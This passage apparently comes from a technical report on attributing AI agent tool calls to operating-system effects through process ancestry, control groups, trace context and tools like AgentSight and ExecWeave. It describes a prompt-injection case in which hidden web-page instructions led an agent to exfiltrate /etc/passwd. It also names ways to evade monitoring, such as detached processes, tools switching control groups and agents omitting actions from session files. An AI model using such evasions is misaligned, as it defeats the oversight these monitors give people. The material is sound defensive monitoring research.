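The hash can be used to compare the requested call with the one that ran. If somebody edits the command before approving it, the hashes in the "requested" and "started" events will differ. They will also differ if components use different spacing or field order for the same JSON, so every component has to format the arguments identically before hashing them. Wong and Chen's system may store JSON in a standardised format instead of its original bytes, in which case a hash of the original won't match the stored copy.

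This record would link call B to process 4120 and, through the kernel's fork records, to processes 4121 and 4130. For call D, the tool server would have to emit its own record with the same call ID.

### Plans and instructions

Many agents write a plan before they act. Suppose the user asks the agent to fix the settings and commit the result, and the model writes a three-step plan to correct config.yaml, run the tests, and commit. The framework could record call B under the second step and the whole plan under the user's instruction. The graph would then have a path from the instruction to `make test`, and from there to the deletion of cache.db.

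This path shows that the instruction came first, that the model wrote that it intended to run the tests, and that something assigned call B to that step. It doesn't show that the instruction caused the call. The framework's standing instructions may tell the model to run the tests after every edit, or the model may have read a file containing the words "always run make test", which an attacker could have put there. The path would be the same whether the instruction, the standing instructions or the file caused the call.

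The prompt ID in Claude Code's telemetry has the same limitation. It groups the events that followed a prompt, including any tool calls the model made because of something it read along the way.

How call B was linked to step two also matters. If the model supplied the step number with its request, the link records the model's stated intention. If the framework assigned the call to whichever step was open at the time, the link shows only that the call was made while that step was open. A graph should distinguish these two kinds of link, because a framework that uses the second method will assign every call to some step, including calls unrelated to the plan.

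The order of tool calls is weak evidence even for ordinary data dependencies. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) explain in *AGENTTRAILS* that neighbouring calls may be unrelated, while a later call may use a result from many steps earlier. Their system reconstructs dependencies from agent logs. It adds a firm edge when a call's arguments contain an identifier from an earlier result, such as a filename or URL, and keeps looser similarities as candidates. To test the system, the team has labelled 234 dependencies by hand in 10 logs, but so far reports only that preliminary results are promising.

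An exact match is better evidence than order, but it isn't conclusive, because the model could have found the same filename in the user's prompt. To test whether an instruction caused a call, someone could rerun the session without the instruction and see whether the call still happens. This would take many runs, because the same task can produce different tool calls each time. It would also measure how much the instruction usually affects the call, which isn't quite the same as whether it caused the call in the original session.

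Plan events have no settled format. *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026) proposes a separate planning operation for OpenTelemetry because planning has its own duration and can fail independently. Other vocabularies, such as *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), leave the plan out and link a tool's execution directly to a model invocation and its prompt.

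Whatever the format, a plan step should have its own object, separate from the call that may carry it out, just as StarFlow kept a predicted file separate from the real one. If the model revises the plan halfway through, each version should also have its own object. Otherwise, calls made under the old plan will appear to belong to the new one.

### Secrets in prompts and arguments

Recording everything is the simplest way to make these events useful, but Wong and Chen warn that complete records can contain source code, passwords and private files. A single command can include an access token. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, and Claude Code omits prompts, responses and tool details from its telemetry unless someone enables them.

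These defaults suit cost monitoring, but they omit much of the information needed for a join. Without tool details, the event for call A no longer contains "config.yaml", so ALchemist's rule for matching file accesses can't be applied to it.

A hash doesn't solve this, because it can confirm that two copies of the arguments are identical but nobody can search it for a filename. It also protects short or predictable text poorly. Anyone who suspects that the command was `make test` can hash those words in the same format and compare the results, and a computer can try every four-digit PIN almost instantly. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret key, prevents this guessing by anyone without the key, but only people with the key can check a match.

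For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference in the span. Wong and Chen's system can similarly save content in a local store under its SHA-256 hash. The store can have stricter access rules than the graph, and an administrator could delete the text after a month without breaking any of the graph's edges. For file tools, the framework could keep the full path in the event and move the other arguments to the store. A path can also reveal sensitive information, but the kernel collector usually records it anyway.

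The Linux audit log can record the arguments of every program that a process runs with `exec`. If the model puts a password in a shell command, hashing the arguments in the agent's events does not hide the password in the audit log.

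## Carrying a tool call's identity into kernel records

When process 4130 deletes cache.db in the example session, the kernel's record has a time, a process ID, a user ID and a file name, but no field for a tool call. A framework can't add such a field, but it can tie call B's ID to something the record contains, or to something Linux copies from each process to its children.

| Carrier | Who sets it | What inherits it | What a kernel collector can record |
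|---|---|---|---|
| The child's process ID | The framework, when it starts the child | Nothing, but fork records lead back to it from every descendant | The PID on each event, and the forks |
| An environment variable | The framework, when it starts the child | Every descendant that keeps its parent's environment | The value, if the collector reads it when a program starts |
| A control group for each call | The framework, or a helper with permission | Every descendant, unless something moves it | The group's ID on each event |
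| Start and end markers | The framework | Nothing | The position of each marker among the system calls |
| A span ID in thread memory | A tracing library inside the framework | Nothing that survives `exec` | The ID, if a probe reads the memory during the system call |
| An ID in a request to a tool server | The framework's MCP client | Nothing, unless the server passes it on | That the server received some bytes |

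Hardly anyone has measured how well these carriers link kernel records to tool calls, so the comparison is based mostly on how Linux and the tracing libraries work.

### Process IDs and ancestry

The framework records call B's ID with its shell's PID, 4120. The call ID stays in this record, and the collector's fork records link 4120 to 4121 and 4130.

This works even for commands that finish very quickly. After a process exits, Linux keeps its entry in the process table until the parent collects its exit status, so the framework can still read the start time needed for the record.

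The collector has to save each fork as it happens, because Linux gives orphaned processes a new parent, usually process 1. The shell (4120) exited seven seconds before 25.00 seconds, so looking up the parent of 4130 at that point would return the new parent. Only a saved fork record still has 4120 as the parent. Cui and colleagues list this as a way for malicious code to evade monitoring. The code starts a child detached from the terminal session, through an intermediate process that exits immediately.

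Collectors that take periodic snapshots of the process table can miss short-lived processes in the chain. Wong and Chen tested their snapshot-based collector on child processes that lived for about 16 milliseconds. It recorded 18 of 30 children when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and none when it took one every 500 milliseconds. If the missing process is a shell, everything the shell started loses its connection to the call.

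A collector can also pass an identity down the process tree as processes start. Agent-Warden does this with eBPF programs, which run inside the kernel when a chosen event occurs. They mark the agent's process, copy the mark to each child at `fork` and keep it through `exec`. Cui and colleagues measured 0.2% to 3.5% extra running time on their test workloads.

The mark has only two values, so it shows whether a process is connected to the agent but not which call started it. Replacing it with a call ID would be easy, but Agent-Warden's rules for passing the mark on would then link some actions to the wrong call. When a child exits, Agent-Warden marks the parent too, so that short-lived intermediate processes don't break the chain. With call IDs, the framework would receive call B's ID when the shell exited, and the framework's later edits would appear to come from B.

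The mark also spreads through files, because an unmarked process that reads a marked file becomes marked. Agent-Warden followed the path to the unrelated monitoring script this way. If a process could hold several call IDs, process 4121 would get call B's ID from its parent and call A's from config.yaml. To determine which of the two calls rewrote the file, the collector would need separate fields for the call that started a process and the calls whose output the process read.

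A collector that keeps a table of PIDs and calls can attach a call to the wrong program when Linux reuses a PID. For example, a leftover entry for 4130 would attach call B to the next program that gets that number. Cui and colleagues built two versions of Agent-Warden, which handle this differently. One uses a table indexed by PID, which works on older kernels but needs explicit cleanup. The other attaches the mark to the kernel's data structure for the process, so Linux discards the mark with the structure.

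### Environment variables

An environment variable is a named string that a program receives when it starts. A child process normally gets a copy of its parent's variables, so an ID that the framework sets for call B's shell also reaches `make`, process 4121 and process 4130 without any special handling by those programs.

OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, a release-candidate specification, describes the usual procedure. The parent copies its environment, adds the trace context to the copy, and starts the child with it. Each child gets a separate copy, so overlapping calls don't receive each other's IDs. If a framework changed its own environment instead, a shell could start with the ID of whichever call had set the variable last. The specification doesn't let tracing libraries start the child themselves, so the framework's developers have to pass the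 copy to the function that launches the shell.

The standard variable, `TRACEPARENT`, has no field for a call ID. If the whole session is one trace, only the span ID distinguishes the calls, and the collector needs the matching `execute_tool` span to map that span ID to a call ID.

The value can also change as it passes from parent to child processes. Suppose `make test` starts a test runner that creates its own spans. The runner passes its children a `TRACEPARENT` with the same trace ID but the runner's own span ID. To trace those children back to call B, a query has to follow the parent links between spans, which fails if the runner never exported its spans. A framework can avoid this by also setting a private variable, such as `AGENT_CALL_ID`, that no tracing library will rewrite.

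The kernel doesn't add environment variables to its event records, and the Linux audit log includes a program's arguments but not its environment. The collector therefore has to read the variables when `exec` runs, or soon afterwards from `/proc`. *process-tracer*, a tool that runs a command and exports spans about it, can take the trace ID and parent span ID from environment variables.

The variable disappears when a program starts a child with a clean environment. `sudo` removes most variables by default, and a container or remote login starts with its own set. A program can also set the variable to another call's ID, because Linux treats it as ordinary text. OpenTelemetry warns against putting sensitive information in environment variables, because other processes and users may be able to read them. A random call ID is fairly harmless, but a framework shouldn't put the user's prompt there.

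### One control group per call

Linux exposes control groups as directories, so the framework creates a directory for call B and starts the shell in that group. The shell's descendants stay in the group even if they fork twice, detach from the terminal or clear their environment.

If the framework starts the shell and then moves it into the group, any children the shell has already started will stay in the old group. Newer kernels can create a process directly inside a chosen group. On older kernels, the framework can start a small launcher that moves itself into the group and then uses `exec` to become the shell.

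An eBPF collector can read the current process's control group ID at every event, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the chain of forks. This makes control groups more robust than ancestry when the collector has missed events. If the collector started 20 seconds into the session, it would have no record of the fork that created process 4130, but 4130 would still be in B's control group.

Linux also reports whether a group has any running processes. A framework could use this to detect that process 4130 is still running after the shell for call B has returned, and record that B's work has not finished. It could also tell the user, or stop the process before it deletes anything.

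The framework needs permission to create groups, which it may not have inside a container. The agent's tools usually run under the same user account as the framework, so a tool might be able to move itself into another call's group. Some programs, such as container software, create their own groups. A group normally contains whole processes, so calls A and C can't have separate groups because both run inside process 4100.

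### Reused shells

Many frameworks keep one shell open for the whole session so that a change of directory in one call still applies in the next. Suppose shell 4120 runs `make test` for call B and later runs another command for a new call, E. The shell's PID and starting environment were fixed at launch, and its control group stays the same unless someone changes it. Using any of these three to identify the call would therefore attribute E's command to B. Wong and Chen point out that a reused process may not produce a new start event for each action, so the kernel's records may not show where one call ends and the next begins.

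The framework could update the environment variable before each command, so that any program the shell then starts gets the right ID. But if the command is `echo debug > config.yaml`, the shell writes the file without starting another program. The collector would have read the shell's environment when the shell started, so it would still attribute the write to B.

Control groups handle this better. When call B's command returns, the framework can move the shell into a group for E. Linux moves only the shell, not its existing children, so process 4130 would stay in B's group, while the shell's own writes and new children would belong to E. The framework must finish the move before it sends E's command, or the shell may start work under B's ID.

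Starting a new shell for every call is simpler and gives each call its own PID, but the framework then has to restore the working directory and any variables the user expects to persist.

### Edits inside the framework

Process 4100 makes call A's edit, but it also handles call C, communicates with the model and saves the session log. To tell these tasks apart, the framework needs an identity that changes while the process is running.

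One option is to send the collector a marker before and after each edit. Either the audit messages or CamFlow's pseudofile could carry these markers. If each marker includes the thread ID, and one thread does the whole edit, the collector can assign that thread's system calls between the markers to call A, excluding calls from other threads.

The framework should send the markers as close to the edit as possible. If it saves its session log on the same thread before sending the end marker, the log file will look like one of A's changes. Markers and system calls may reach the collector through separate buffers, so the collector should sort them by kernel timestamp, not arrival order. If the framework crashes before sending the end marker, the collector has to close the call when the process exits.

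The tracing library can also keep the active span's ID in thread-local storage, where each thread has its own copy of a variable. When a thread makes a system call, an eBPF probe reads its ID and adds it to the event, so the framework doesn't have to send a message for each edit.

This mechanism comes from profilers, which periodically interrupt a program to see which code is running. Elastic, a search and monitoring software company, explains that a profiler running outside the program needs the active trace and span for each thread, but the service name for each process. OpenTelemetry's contributors have split the work in the same way.

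Process context covers whole processes. *OTEP* (ivoanjo, 2025), an OpenTelemetry enhancement proposal that the project merged in April 2026, describes a standard format in which a program can publish to outside readers its resource attributes, such as its service name (Elastic). scottgerring (2026) wrote a Linux-only version for Rust programs, which publishes the attributes in a memory area named `OTEL_CTX`. The attributes could identify process 4100 as an agent framework, but they would be the same during calls A and C.

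Joining tool calls to kernel records requires thread context, which makes the current trace and span IDs available for each thread. Scottgerring presents process context as a first step toward it. Each language's tracing library has to add support for thread context, and runtimes such as Node.js and Go need separate solutions because they switch one thread between many tasks.

OpenTelemetry's *Correlating Profiles to OBI Traces* proposes a third method, in which two eBPF tools share trace context through a table in the kernel. OBI, OpenTelemetry's eBPF instrumentation, traces programs from outside, so the application needs no changes. This suits a web server, whose requests arrive over the network. It wouldn't help much with call A, because nothing visible from outside shows when the framework starts running its edit function, so the framework would have to supply that information.

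Thread memory can also help with call B. When the framework calls `fork`, a probe can read B's span ID from the calling thread, and the collector can attach it to process 4120. This step is needed because `exec` replaces the program's memory, so an ID stored there doesn't reach the shell. Once attached to the process, the ID can pass to the shell's children in the same way as Agent-Warden's mark.

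### Event loops and pool threads

Thread IDs and thread memory work well only if the thread that starts a tool call also makes its system calls. This often isn't the case in asynchronous frameworks, where an event loop runs many tasks on one main thread. For example, the JavaScript runtime Node.js hands most asynchronous file operations to a small pool of worker threads.

Suppose the framework is editing config.yaml for call A and settings.json for another call, F:

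1. The main thread sets its current ID to A and asks for config.yaml to be written.
2. While it waits, it switches to F and sets its current ID to F.
3. A worker thread writes config.yaml.

The worker thread has no call ID in its memory, or possibly an old one from an earlier job, and the main thread's call ID is now F. Reading the ID from either thread would link the write to no call or to the wrong one. Markers have the same problem because the worker thread performs the write but sent no markers.

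The code that adds a job to the queue must save the tool call's ID with the job, and the worker must set that ID before starting the job and clear it afterwards. OpenTelemetry has a Python package, still in beta in May 2026, that carries trace context from one thread to another. The package produces no telemetry of its own, and a Python context variable isn't automatically in the memory that a kernel probe reads, so other code must still copy the ID there.

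A JavaScript framework can't easily do this, because Node.js manages its thread pool in native code. It could use synchronous file functions for edits instead. These run on the main thread, and no other JavaScript runs on that thread until the write finishes, so a marker before and after the write is unambiguous. But every other task has to wait, which is probably acceptable for a small configuration file but not for a large file on a slow network drive.

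The framework could also start a helper process for each edit. Call A would then have its own PID and could have its own control group. This adds one process per edit but removes the need to follow work between threads. PASSv2 avoided that need by having a program pass the data and the record of its origin in the same `pass_write` call, so it didn't matter which thread made the call.

### Servers that started earlier

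Call D can't give process 3900 a PID, an environment or a control group, so the ID has to be in the request.

A final-status proposal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents how clients put trace context in a request's `_meta` field. Keys in this field normally need a prefix based on a domain name, but the proposal exempts the standard trace context keys so that different implementations use the same names. The protocol's C# developer kit already put trace context in `_meta` before the proposal.

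With the context in the request, linking the commit to call D takes these steps:

1. The framework puts D's trace context in `_meta` and sends the request.
2. The server reads the context.
3. The server writes .git/index while keeping D's context attached to that work.
4. The server discloses that the write belonged to D, or makes the ID visible to a kernel probe.

If the server stops after the second step, the kernel's records still show only that process 3900 received some bytes and later wrote a file. A collector could read the ID from an unencrypted message, but the message wouldn't show which of the server's later writes belonged to the request.

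If the server handles several requests at once, the problem described earlier applies here too, and the server needs markers, thread memory or explicit disclosure to separate them. The task is easier if the server runs `git` as a child process, because it can give the child an environment variable or a control group for D. The server's record is its own account of what it did, so it has the same limits on trust as any disclosed provenance.

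A matching ID doesn't prove that the request caused the change. In Wong and Chen's system, a link can have an exact identity and still be non-causal. This distinction is useful with Git, where a command that only checks a repository's status can also update .git/index. If a server ran such a command while handling D, the write to .git/index would correctly have D's ID even if the commit had failed.

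Some servers start during the session, and ancestry can link their work to the wrong call. This can be worse than having no link at all, as with process 3900. Build tools such as Gradle can leave a background server running to speed up later builds. If call B starts this server, it will be a descendant of B's shell and a member of B's control group. When call E starts another build ten minutes later, the same server does the work. The graph then wrongly attributes E's changes to B, and the server's ancestry and control group both appear to support that attribution.

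Containers can also break the chain of parent processes linking a command to its tool call. The `docker` command sends a request to a background service, which arranges for the container to start, so the container's processes don't descend from the shell that ran the command. The framework could label the container with the call ID, or record the container's own control group.

If the server runs on another machine, the local kernel can record the connection but not the server's file changes. Wong and Chen note that only extra telemetry from the server's side can fill this gap.

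### The four-call session, solved

The simplest rule for the example session attributes each change to the call that was open when it happened, but it gives no answer if several were open. A better method uses B's recorded PID and the fork records for anything outside the framework, and uses time only to choose among calls that ran inside it. The last column covers the case where, in addition, a server receives D's ID and discloses it with the write.

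| Change | Call that made it | The only open call | Ancestry, with time for edits inside the framework | The same, with an ID disclosed by the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4100 writes config.yaml | A | No answer | A | A |
| 4121 rewrites config.yaml | B | No answer | B | B |
| 4130 deletes cache.db | B | C (wrong) | B | B |
| 3900 writes .git/index | D | D | No answer | D |

Matching by time alone can't determine whether A or B made each of the two changes to config.yaml, and it wrongly attributes the deletion of cache.db to a request to read a file. It attributes the update to .git/index correctly, but it would have given the same result if the user's code editor had updated the index at 30.20.

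Process ancestry links both of B's changes to B. The framework's records show that B ran in a shell, so only A could have made the first write from inside process 4100. Ancestry doesn't connect the server's write to a tool call, but the disclosed ID does.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The framework recorded B's PID, and recorded that A and C ran inside its own process.
- The collector saved every fork and used the same clock as the framework.
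- Call B had its own shell, and that shell did not start a server that other calls used.
- No other call inside the framework overlapped with A, and the framework wrote nothing for its own purposes during A.
- The server kept D's ID attached to the right write and reported it correctly.

The assumption that calls don't overlap is probably the weakest, since frameworks often run several file operations at once. If another edit had been open inside process 4100 at 10.20, ancestry and time could not have shown which edit made the first write. Thread memory or markers could have, provided they also followed the write onto any pool thread.

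Using an environment variable or control group would lead to the same three answers as using ancestry here. The answers would differ between methods if the collector started late or a test used `sudo`.

Four changes in an invented session can show how each method fails, but not how often. The answers also cover only which call started the work, not where the text in config.yaml came from.

### Agent libOS and a runtime that records the chain

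A framework can carry out the file operations itself and record the call as it does so, instead of reconstructing the link. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes such a runtime. A library operating system provides services such as processes, files and permissions from a library instead of the kernel. In Agent libOS, an agent's tools reach files, Git, shells and remote servers through functions called primitives, which check permissions and record what they do.

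A file edit goes through these steps:

1. The runtime opens a record for the tool call.
2. The file primitive works out exactly which file the call wants to change and checks whether the agent may change it.
3. In a single database transaction, the runtime saves its intention to make the change and links it to the call's record.
4. The runtime checks the permissions again and makes the change.
5. It saves the outcome as committed, failed or unknown, along with links to the audit record.

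A query can then follow typed links from the model's response through the tool call and the primitive to the effect, without matching PIDs or timestamps. The links describe the structure of the work, but Zhang doesn't claim they show why the model made the request.

Saving the intention before starting a change serves a similar purpose to PASSv2's write-ahead provenance. If the runtime crashes after it starts a change but before it records the outcome, the change may or may not have happened. The runtime marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't retry automatically. It can determine the outcome later only if the tool has a defined way to check. In the crash tests, all six ordered cases ended as intended. A record that "call A may have changed this file" is more useful to a reader of the graph than no record or one stating that the edit failed.

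Zhang also ran 33 scripted tasks with the full runtime. The runtime performed 119 effects, all with matching audit records. This is good evidence that the bookkeeping works on those tasks. But the tasks and the runtime came from the same project, and the count includes only effects that the runtime was designed to record, so it doesn't measure how much else happens on a computer. Zhang reports no figures for how much the recording slows an agent down.

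Agent libOS does not try to cover the whole host. Zhang acknowledges that it can't observe code that bypasses its primitives, which an approved shell command or native program can do. In the four-call session, the runtime would record the edit in call A and the fact that call B ran `make test`, but it would have no separate records of 4121 rewriting config.yaml or 4130 deleting cache.db.

Agent libOS has its own Git functions, and a commit made through them would be linked directly to call D. In the example, however, the agent uses a separate tool server, so the runtime would record the request and the reply but not the server's write to .git/index.

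The Git functions do provide one check on changes from outside. Before changing the repository, the agent must supply a token representing the repository's state when the agent last read it. The runtime holds a lock and compares the token with the current state. If the agent got its token before running the tests, and the token covered config.yaml, the rewrite by 4121 would make the comparison fail. The runtime would detect that something had changed, but not what changed it.

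A kernel collector could supply the missing events, but it would need information from the runtime to link them to tool calls. Agent libOS's "processes" are objects inside one ordinary Python program, so they all share one PID. The runtime would have to report the PID or control group of every shell it starts, and a thread or marker for each edit it makes itself.

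## Inferring the link from outside the agent

Most agent frameworks don't report the PIDs of the shells they start, and users of a closed-source framework can't add code to do so. To get a joined graph, these users have to watch the agent from outside and infer which request led to which effect. An ID carried along with the work would be stronger evidence, but three recent systems have had partial success without one.

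AgentSight reads the agent's conversation with the model and matches it to kernel events. ExecWeave looks for the processes that ran the commands an agent reports. Agent-Warden does not use the conversation and instead tracks everything the agent has influenced on the machine.

### Reading encrypted model traffic

Agent frameworks differ widely in their internals and change often, but all of them go through the kernel to reach files and through the network to reach a hosted model. In *AgentSight*, Zheng and colleagues call monitoring these two points "boundary tracing".

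Like Agent-Warden, the method uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel when chosen events occur. When an administrator loads such a program, the kernel first checks that it will finish and that it accesses only the memory it is allowed to use. The program can store data in tables called maps and send records through a buffer to an ordinary program outside the kernel.

An eBPF program can also attach to a function in ordinary software. AgentSight uses this to read the model traffic. Many programs send and receive encrypted data with two functions from the OpenSSL library, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`. A framework passes its prompt to `SSL_write` as readable text, and the library encrypts it. AgentSight copies the prompt just before encryption and the model's reply just after decryption, so it needs neither the encryption key nor the framework's help.

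The reply includes the tool calls and their arguments, so an outside observer can see roughly the same list of requests as the framework has, but not the approvals or when the tools started.

Other eBPF programs report when processes start, open files or connect to the network. A filter in the kernel discards events that don't come from the agent or its descendants. AgentSight then uses three kinds of evidence to link a reply to an action:

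- Ancestry: the process that acted descends from the agent.
- Time: the action came soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Arguments: a filename, URL or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

Zheng and colleagues don't explain how AgentSight combines these or what it does when they disagree. They call the links definitive in one part of the paper and, more accurately, heuristic in another.

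Suppose the reply requesting calls A and B in the four-call session arrived at 9.95 seconds. Both writes to config.yaml came from the agent's process tree within half a second of the reply, so AgentSight could correctly link both to it. AgentSight would have only the filename to choose between the two calls, and the filename wrongly favours A for both writes, as in the simple join by name.

The time evidence would again suggest that call C deleted cache.db. The write to .git/index would not appear, because the filter would discard events from the tool server, which doesn't descend from the agent.

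The window is also short for the way people use agents. `make test` ran for almost eight seconds, so most of its effects fall outside the window and can be linked only by ancestry and arguments. If the user takes four seconds to approve a command, the window closes before the command starts.

Argument matching can also fail because the command that runs may not be the one the model wrote. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines changes made by the host program's wrapper and by the interface that launches the process. The wrapper and interface caused 56 of the 102 failures that people had labelled. Ordinary calls presumably change less often than failed ones, but people are most likely to investigate failed calls.

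### What AgentSight's tests measured

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. Bao and colleagues later repeated these measurements with similar tasks, as a comparison for their own tool, AgentLoupe.

| Task | Extra time, AgentSight team | Extra time, Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% |
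| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both sets of results average 2.9%, hence AgentSight's claim of less than 3% overhead. The figures for single tasks are less reliable. The 4.9% for writing code is 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds, and a hosted model's response time can easily vary by that much. Still, two teams found a small overhead, which is probably right for this kind of work.

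The AgentSight team also describes three case studies:

- A coding agent had to download and build a C project. The project's README sent it to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent read /etc/passwd and sent it to another server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed them to a second language model, which recognised an attack.
- A research agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments. The second model identified the loop.
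- Six coding agents worked on one repository. The trace contained 3,153 events after merging and showed agents waiting for each other's file locks.

None of these cases measures how many links were correct. In the first case, the second model could have detected the attack from the theft of /etc/passwd even if AgentSight had linked several other events to the wrong reply. Zheng and colleagues also don't report a harmless version of the task, so the case can't show how often the second model raises a false alarm.

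### AgentSight's current release and its namesake

By August 2026, AgentSight had reached version 1.0.29. It can record Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other agents, and export the model calls it captures as OpenTelemetry spans.

The encryption functions are harder to find than the original design suggests, because Claude Code and Node.js contain their own copies of the encryption library and a probe on the system's copy captures nothing from them. AgentSight now searches the program's own file for the functions. This doesn't work for the code editor Cursor, whose encryption code is hard to locate and whose messages are in a binary format that AgentSight can't interpret as model calls.

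AgentSight reads the session files that Cursor writes. It also uses agents' session files on Windows and macOS, and on Linux when the user lacks the administrator rights that eBPF requires. This is a sensible fallback, but it loses the independence that was the reason for observing from outside the agent. An agent can then hide an action from AgentSight by leaving it out of its session file, unless another source records it.

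The documentation puts the overhead at less than 3% of CPU use, but the paper measured completion time. It gives no error rate for the links.

A separate tool has the same name and the same command, `agentsight`. Alibaba Cloud's *Using AgentSight* (2026) describes it as an eBPF monitor that counts tokens, logs model calls and process launches, and can restart an agent that hangs. It supports only OpenClaw and Copilot Shell, and Alibaba Cloud includes it in the Agentic Edition of its Linux distribution. The test results above apply only to the tool by Zheng and colleagues.

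### How ExecWeave links a command to a process

ExecWeave gets its list of tool calls from the agent's hooks, logs or framework adapter, so it needs more cooperation from the agent than AgentSight does. But agents seldom report which process ran a command, so ExecWeave has to infer the process.

Wong and Chen define the link as a partial mapping, meaning that a command may have no process assigned to it. If s is a reported command and K(s) is the set of observed processes that match it, the rule is:

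```
link(s) = p       if K(s) contains only p
link(s) = none    otherwise
```

To find K(s), ExecWeave works through these steps:

1. It reads the command and gives up if it can't identify a separate program to look for. This rules out some shell syntax and commands that the shell carries out itself.
2. It opens a time window when the agent reports the command. The window closes after three seconds, or earlier if the call finishes or the agent reports a later command.
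3. It collects the processes that started or executed a program during the window.
4. It keeps those that match by program name, by the start of the command line or by the exact arguments.

If only one process remains, ExecWeave draws an edge from the tool call to that process and labels it "inferred" and "non-causal". The edge includes the supporting events and a score between 0.80 and 0.95, which describes the kind of match and isn't a probability. If two processes match, ExecWeave draws no edge rather than using the score to choose between them.

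OmegaLog and ALchemist assigned every record to a unit, even when the evidence was poor. Abstaining, as ExecWeave does, is safer but could leave many ordinary commands unlinked. For example, large projects often have a Makefile that runs `make` again in each subdirectory. If that happens within three seconds of call B, several processes named `make` match and B gets no edge.

Even a correct edge may not cover everything the call did. In the four-call session, the framework starts shell 4120, which then runs `make test`. If ExecWeave links call B to the `make` process instead of the shell, the edge doesn't cover the shell's other children, including process 4130, which deleted cache.db.

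The rule covers only commands, so it doesn't apply to call A's edit, which happens inside the framework. It doesn't cover call D either, because that call's tool server was already running and doesn't necessarily start a process to handle the request.

### False uniqueness

A single remaining candidate is good evidence only if ExecWeave observed all the others. Suppose a model requests `git status` and `git commit` in the same reply, the agent reports both at the same instant, and the framework runs them together. Both processes are named `git`, so each matches both commands. If ExecWeave observes both processes, it draws no edges.

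Now suppose the `git status` process finishes too quickly for ExecWeave to detect. The `git commit` process is the only candidate left for either command, so ExecWeave links both calls to it. The graph then shows a harmless status check making a commit. Wong and Chen call this false uniqueness.

The researchers tested ExecWeave on artificial event streams. When several matching processes were visible, ExecWeave made no link, while a version that always chose the nearest process in time made false links. When the researchers removed the true process and left one false match, ExecWeave could link the command to it. A simpler rule that compared only program paths did as well on these tests as ExecWeave's full set of matching rules, so there is no evidence yet that the extra rules help.

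These tests show that the abstention rule works as designed, but they don't measure its accuracy on real agents. The rate of false uniqueness there depends on how often the collector misses a process and how often a similar one is running at the time.

One possible safeguard is to require a second kind of evidence. AcTrail, another tool for watching agents from outside, does this to detect when one agent starts another. It counts a process launched as `claude -p` as an agent only if that process also sends a request to a model. Commands such as `git status` don't have such an obvious second sign.

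### How often polling misses a process

ExecWeave's portable collector relies on snapshots, so it can miss a short-lived process that starts and exits between two of them. The chance that a snapshot catches a process should be about the process's lifetime divided by the interval between snapshots, up to a maximum of 100%. For example, if a process lives for 20 milliseconds and the snapshots are 100 milliseconds apart, the chance is about 20%.

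Wong and Chen measured this by starting child processes at random points between snapshots, with 30 trials for each combination of lifetime and interval. The last column below is the simple calculation, which isn't in their paper.

| Requested sleep | Measured lifetime | Snapshot interval | Children detected | Expected from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 16.4 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 (60%) | 82% |
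| 5 ms | 16.2 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 | 3% |
| 25 ms | 36.2 ms | 50 ms | 17 of 30 (57%) | 72% |
| 50 ms | 61.4 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 (70%) | 61% |
| 250 ms | 262.6 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 (43%) | 53% |
| 500 ms | 512.8 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The "5 ms" child lived for about 16 milliseconds because starting and stopping a process also takes time. ExecWeave detected it less often than the ratio predicts, even at the shortest interval the tool allows. The process probably doesn't appear in snapshots taken at the start or end of its measured lifetime, and snapshots can also run late.

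This is a serious limitation because agents run many commands that finish within tens of milliseconds. An eBPF collector avoids it because the kernel runs the eBPF program each time a process starts. But AgentSight's `top` command also falls back to process snapshots when it can't use eBPF.

### Grades for the evidence

ExecWeave gives each finding in the graph a grade for the kind of evidence behind it:

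| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | A system-call record that names the process and has a "causal" label |
| B | A process snapshot with a "causal" label |
| C | An observation tied only to the session, or one with a "non-causal" label |
| D | An inference |
| U | Evidence that ExecWeave can't classify, or no supporting edge |

A finding gets the lowest grade of any edge it relies on. For example, an edge based on a system-call record that process 4121 opened config.yaml for writing could get an A. The edge from call B to the `make` process is inferred, so it gets a D. The finding that call B changed config.yaml relies on both edges and therefore also gets a D.

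ExecWeave's grades are useful because they keep a guess from seeming more credible when it is linked to a strong system-call record. But they don't measure how likely a finding is to be true. An inferred link gets a D whether `make` was the only program running or one of six, with the other five missed by the collector. ExecWeave also relies on its data sources to label their records correctly, so a false record from a faulty adapter could get an A.

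Wong and Chen deliberately leave how harmful an action was out of the grades. For example, the evidence for a database deletion can be weaker than the evidence for reading a public web page.

### ExecWeave's overhead and its one real run

Wong and Chen measured the portable collector's overhead by running programs that repeatedly wrote, read and hashed files and started child processes. Each program did the same amount of work with and without ExecWeave.

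| File iterations | Time without ExecWeave | Time with ExecWeave | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| 4,000 | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
| 20,000 | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

The 408.8% slowdown amounts to less than 0.4 seconds, which includes starting and stopping the collector. The 62.3% slowdown is more worrying because the program ran long enough for that fixed overhead to matter less. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down by a smaller percentage, but Wong and Chen didn't measure one.

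The portable collector also can't identify which process changed a file. It receives a notification that config.yaml changed during the session, but the notification doesn't include a PID. To link file changes to processes, ExecWeave needs its other Linux collector, which uses the tracing tool strace to record the system calls of a program and its descendants. The published overhead figures don't include strace, so the overhead of the version that can best link tool calls to file changes is unknown.

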